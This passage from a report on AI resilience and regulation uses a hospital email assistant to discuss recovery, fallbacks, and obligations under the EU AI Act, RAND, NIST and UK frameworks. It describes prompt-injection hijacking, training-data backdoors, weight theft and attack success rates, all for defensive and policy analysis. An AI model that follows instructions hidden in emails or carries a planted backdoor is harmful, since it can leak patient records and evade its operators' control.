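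Restoring a backup can erase legitimate data along with false data. If someone hijacked the assistant on Monday and staff noticed on Friday, restoring Sunday's backup would remove the false appointments but also five days of real ones. A log of every change the assistant made would let staff reverse only the suspicious ones. Pan and colleagues recommend recording, for each item an agent stores, where it came from, who authorised it and whether it can be recovered.

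Some actions can't be undone. The hospital can cancel an appointment, but it can't take back a test result sent to a stranger. It could hold outgoing letters for 15 minutes to give staff or a slower, more thorough filter time to stop any that shouldn't be sent. The delay would matter little for routine letters, and urgent ones could go to a clerk for immediate approval.

Reloading an earlier version of a model helps only if that version is clean. Suppose an attacker has taught the hospital's junk filter to discard mail from one laboratory. If the hospital has kept dated copies of the filter and of the messages staff marked as junk, it can restore a copy from before the attack, remove the false marks and retrain, probably within a day. But the restored copy will lack everything the filter had learned about genuine junk since that copy was saved.

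A large language model poisoned during its first stage of training has no clean earlier version to restore. Unlearning may leave the backdoor partly active, and retraining from scratch requires first finding perhaps 250 poisoned documents among billions. Switching to another model would be faster for the hospital, provided that model wasn't trained on the same poisoned documents.

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once other people have copied them. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day because its customers use it through servers that Anthropic or its partners control. If someone stole the parameters, or Anthropic published them, each copy would keep working on its owner's computer. Anthropic couldn't add a new filter, watch for misuse or close an account. It could ask websites to take copies down, but private copies would remain. For these models, the developer has to do its safety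 work before release and protect the files from theft.

### Working without the AI system

Essential work has to continue while engineers investigate. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) calls for "acceptable performance" under degraded conditions, but a hospital needs to decide beforehand what "acceptable" means and who can order the switch to a fallback.

Pan and colleagues advise defining an operating envelope, which lists the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which a system has been shown to work. The hospital might limit its assistant to routine mail about existing patients and send everything else to a clerk. They also consider a system successful when it detects that it lacks the information to answer and passes the case to a person. A test that counts every such handoff as a failure would encourage vendors to sell assistants that guess.

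Because most alarms are false, the hospital shouldn't switch the assistant off every time one sounds. It could hold a single suspicious email for a clerk to review, stop the assistant from sending mail if there are several in an hour, and shut it down at any sign of leaked records. Staff should be able to take these steps without the vendor's help.

A driver has less time to take over than a hospital clerk, who may have minutes. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 150 metres while an inattentive driver spends five seconds working out what is happening. A driverless car therefore has to reach a safe place by itself when it leaves its operating limits. Waymo's stalled taxis showed that stopping is not always safe, and that remote helpers can be overwhelmed when many cars need them at once.

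On a power grid, an AI system might recommend how much each plant should generate, while ordinary software rejects any instruction that would overload a line. Operators also need a way to run the grid by hand, which requires equipment with manual controls and people who know how to use them. In December 2015, attackers broke into Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches manually. The attack did not involve AI, but the same fallback would work just as well after an AI failure.

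People can lose such skills when a machine does the work. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in about 22% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload. But the drop is a good reason for the hospital to have clerks sort some of the mail themselves every week, even if the assistant is faster.

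A drill can test whether the fallback works. The hospital could switch off the assistant one morning without telling the clerks, while a supervisor watches for urgent messages. It could then measure how long the clerks took to notice, how many messages were waiting by noon and how long the oldest urgent one had waited. The drill might also show that the list of emergency contacts was stored in the disabled system.

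### Systems meant to improve under attack

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should not only recover from stress but also get stronger under it, a quality the writer Nassim Taleb calls "antifragile". They recommend supplementing ordinary safeguards by exposing systems to rare and difficult events throughout their use, in simulations or on a small scale where failures are recoverable.

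They argue in part that catastrophic surprises are inevitable. They define the robustness gap as the difference in results between the best plan for the real world and the plan that looks best to a system with mistaken beliefs. They cite a theorem that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, some set of mistaken beliefs makes this gap disastrous. But the theorem proves only that such beliefs are possible, not that a particular system has them, so it doesn't show that disaster is inevitable.

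*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design modeled on the immune system. It combines fast safety checks with slower, more careful ones, and lessons from the slow checks gradually become part of the fast ones. A "safety wind tunnel" subjects the system to simulated attacks. The system starts within a verified safety margin, and every upgrade has to stay within it. If something unforeseen takes the system outside the margin, its operators halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a trusted checkpoint.

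This reasoning depends on verifying every upgrade correctly. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe upgrade, and every upgrade were unsafe, the chance of approving at least one in 100 would be about 63%. The immune system is also an imperfect model because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a species can survive the death of individuals, but an advanced AI system might cause irreversible harm the first time it fails.

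Experiments support a more modest version of both proposals. The filter that Peng and colleagues retrained became better at stopping attack variations it hadn't seen, and Anthropic's engineers used successful attacks to design better filters. Jin and Lee cite other examples of systems that improve through repeated testing, but concede that these show only parts of what they mean by antifragility. The Go program KataGo kept losing to new attackers after its developers had trained it on the old attack, which is a reason not to expect more.

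If a filter retrains automatically on reported attacks, attackers can also poison its training data by submitting false reports. The hospital should have a person check a sample of new training examples, test each update on ordinary mail and keep the previous version ready to restore.

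## Laws, standards and security levels

A hospital can limit what its AI assistant can do, but only the vendor can test the model, retrain it or publish its failure rates. Laws and standards could require vendors to do this. The most detailed legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond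 to, resolve and control for" attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

That list covers much more than keeping attackers out, and is close to NIST's idea of resilience. The article is weaker on what happens after a failure. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a buyer can't assume that a compliant product has either.

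The duty to perform consistently could mean keeping a steady average from month to month, which even an erratic assistant can do, or getting the same result on the same task every time. The Princeton researchers found that agents' consistency from run to run had improved much less than their accuracy, so the second, stricter reading would be much harder to meet.

Providers have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires those instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity a buyer can expect, but the Act doesn't specify a unit for either. A vendor could report the success rate of a fixed list of attacks, which is little evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who adapts.

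Many fragile systems fall outside Article 15 because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. Software that prioritises emergency patients is high-risk, but an assistant that books appointments and answers routine mail probably isn't, even if a stranger's email could make it leak every record it has access to.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

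| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Article 15 may therefore never apply to a triage system that a private clinic installs in November 2027. Replacing the underlying model, which vendors do every few months, might count as a significant change and end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

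One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and doesn't set a level of security.

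The cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It covers five kinds of threat: poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. "Control" means limiting the consequences so that the system can keep operating within acceptable risk, which is close to containment. The draft also has clauses on when to repeat tests and how much testers should assume an attacker knows.

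The standard states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that it offers no guarantee against every attack, which matches the mathematical and laboratory evidence. It also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another, if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but a provider could use it to avoid expensive tests.

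The draft is less convincing in how it divides its space. It defines indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative AI takes up about one page of more than 50. The clause on acceptance criteria, which should define what counts as passing a test, is even shorter.

The public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had by then adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in consultation. Any comments then wait for the next version. This saves time, but a draft could be published with a serious gap that a tester had spotted in July. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how these standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development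 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus gives companies another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This doesn't apply to accuracy or robustness. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

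### The most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets different duties for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity in the Act as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

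These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It first used these powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The demand came a few weeks after security incidents at several large AI companies. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

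The Commission hasn't requested harmonised standards for these models. Instead, it points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Parliament briefing, however, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to define adequate security for a model. It describes five levels of protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Each level is defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

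| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
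| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

People can debate and partly test a claim that a system is secure if the claim specifies the attacker. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5), and that doing so would take years of research and help from national security agencies.

Some of the recommended measures resemble the containment used for agents. For example, a company can cap how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte can leave each day, even a thief with a valid password would need almost three years to copy them over the network, which gives the company time to notice.

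Leading developers have mostly described their security in their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, so it is roughly SL3 without the full protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed types of security control without giving a RAND level. None of the companies claimed in these documents to have reached SL4, and outsiders have little way to check the claims they do make.

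The October 2026 theft from Binance, which the FBI blamed on a North Korean group, suggests why the difference between SL3 and SL4 matters. The theft was of cryptocurrency, but an AI company that prepares only for criminals might also lose its model weights to attackers this patient.

RAND's security levels apply only to theft, so a developer could fully protect a model's weights and still sell an assistant that follows malicious instructions in an email. The levels also focus mostly on prevention, because nobody can recover weights once a thief has copied them.

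### American and British guidance

In the United States, NIST is preparing two sets of voluntary guidance. One, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Recovery is one of the framework's six main functions, alongside governing, identifying, protecting, detecting and responding. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the profile was a preliminary draft in January, and another public draft will precede the final version. Security managers had told NIST that they already had full workloads and needed help setting priorities. Participants in its working sessions also said that ownership of AI risk was unclear, which would leave nobody responsible for switching off a hijacked assistant.

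The other set, called control overlays, is more practical. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls for ordinary computer systems, including backups and recovery plans. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular situation. In August 2026, NIST was still developing overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and the work of AI developers. The hospital's assistant would fall under generative AI assistants or single agents. NIST acknowledges that existing frameworks can't fully address evasion, model theft and other attacks on machine learning, so an overlay built from older controls will probably be strongest on permissions, logs and backups.

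Britain published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. The code is more explicit about recovery than Article 15. Developers and operators should write and test plans for handling incidents and restoring the system, and operators should be able to return it to a known good state. This is much easier for a corrupted appointment list than for a language model poisoned in its first stage of training, because such a model has no clean earlier version.

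ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, turned the code into a European standard. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) sets baseline requirements in 16 pages and excludes systems that academics build only for research. Slovenia adopted it as a national standard in January 2026. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a vendor that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the Act.

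### Who is responsible for an agent

An agent usually involves several companies, and each can assume that another has tested it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is meant to prevent this. Its section on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles. One is adversarial resilience, an agent's ability to "withstand, detect, and recover from" attacks.

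Under this principle, model developers attack the model before releasing it. Agent developers attack the whole agent, including its tools and its interactions with other agents, and keep doing so as it changes. Deployers test their own connections and suppliers, for instance by simulating a compromised tool. Cloud platforms provide testing services such as automatic scans. All four groups share information about threats.

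For the hospital's assistant, the model's developer would test resistance to hidden instructions, the vendor would test whether a hijacked assistant could misuse the booking system, and the hospital would test the link to its own records. This division is sensible because each party tests what it can see. But few hospitals have the staff to do their part, so the hospital would probably have to pay the vendor or a specialist to do it.

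The duties listed under this principle all concern testing and sharing information. None makes anyone responsible for recovery, even though the definition includes it. A separate principle covers interrupting an agent, but somebody still has to reverse its actions, tell patients and keep the clinic open. The report is also voluntary. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and call for stronger incentives to use them.

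The table shows where each text stood at the latest date available.

| Text | Status | Legally binding | What it asks on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Final, applies from December 2027 | Yes | Respond to and resolve attacks where appropriate; backups optional |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Final, in force | Yes | Report serious incidents and corrective measures |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | No | Separate clauses on responding and resolving |
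| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, January 2026 | No | Recovery is a main function |
| NIST control overlays | In development, August 2026 | No | Draws on controls for backup and recovery |
| UK code | Final | No | Tested recovery plans and a known good state |
| ETSI standard | Final | No | Largely follows the UK code |
| Singapore Consensus | Final | No | Part of the definition, but assigned to nobody |

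Voluntary arrangements can still get security flaws fixed. According to NIST, the US government centre that tests AI models had reported flaws to three leading American companies by January 2026, and the companies had fixed all of them. But those companies had agreed to cooperate, and the companies most in need of testing may not agree.

### Whether a 0.5% attack success rate is "resilient"

In Gray Swan's public competition, 0.5% of attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate among 13 models. A vendor that built a high-risk system on that model might have to show that the system was resilient under Article 15.

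The Act ties cybersecurity measures to the circumstances and the risks, so the 0.5% figure alone can't show whether the system is "resilient". This approach is more sensible than requiring that no attack succeed, a test that every system in the competition would fail. It is also more sensible than requiring a system to be as good as the best available, because this system would then pass only until someone released a better one.

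The attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in that model's results. It would therefore be accurate for the vendor to report that the model resisted 99.5% of attempts, or for a critic to report that people broke it in 35% of scenarios.

The risk also depends on the attacker. If a hospital receives one hostile email every 100 days and each has a 0.5% chance of success, it can expect a successful hijacking about once every 55 years. But a determined attacker who sends 139 independent messages in one day has about a 50% chance of succeeding that day.

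A regulator could demand proof that fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeed. If the attacks are independent, a tester would need to see 598 in a row fail to show this with 95% confidence. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the limit, would fail this test about 45% of the time, because the test allows no successful attacks. A larger test that allowed a few would be fairer but would cost more. Either way, the result would apply only to attackers like the ones in the test.

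An attack success rate measures robustness, but resilience also depends on what happens after an attack succeeds. A 0.5% success rate may be acceptable if a hijacked assistant can open only one patient's record and staff can cut off its access in five minutes, but it is far too high if the assistant can send out the whole database overnight. To demonstrate resilience, a vendor would have to report how much a hijacked system can reach, how quickly someone would notice, and how long it takes to restore service.

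### Vague duties and precise ones

Critics can fairly say that words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "as resilient as possible" are too vague. Careful vendors can't tell when they have done enough, careless vendors can argue that they already have, and two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The missing standards make this worse, and EU lawmakers cited them as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

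The opposite worry is that precise rules would soon be out of date. The Commission requested its standards in May 2023, when few companies had agents that could read email and act on it, and the cybersecurity standard was still unfinished three and a half years later. UK AISI compared safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first model's safeguards lasted ten minutes, so it would have failed a rule requiring them to hold for an hour, which the second model would have met easily.

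A precise rule can also reward systems that are not secure. If a standard had required AI systems to resist a published list of prompt injections, GPT-5 Mini could have passed with a perfect score, even though an adaptive attack hijacked it in 75% of cases. Vendors would train their models on the list, which would improve their scores faster than their security.

Both objections are strongest against rules about how well a model resists attack, because attacks and models change so quickly. Regulators can instead set precise rules for how models are tested, requiring adaptive attacks, a minimum amount of effort and publication of the results, while a technical body updates the attacks every few months. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards works somewhat like this, since it refers to known and easily discovered jailbreaks.

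Rules about containment and recovery should last much longer, because they don't depend on which model the hospital uses. A regulator could set three requirements that an inspector could check in an afternoon: an agent can't alter its own logs or backups, the operator can cut off its access without the vendor's help, and staff practise working without it once a year.
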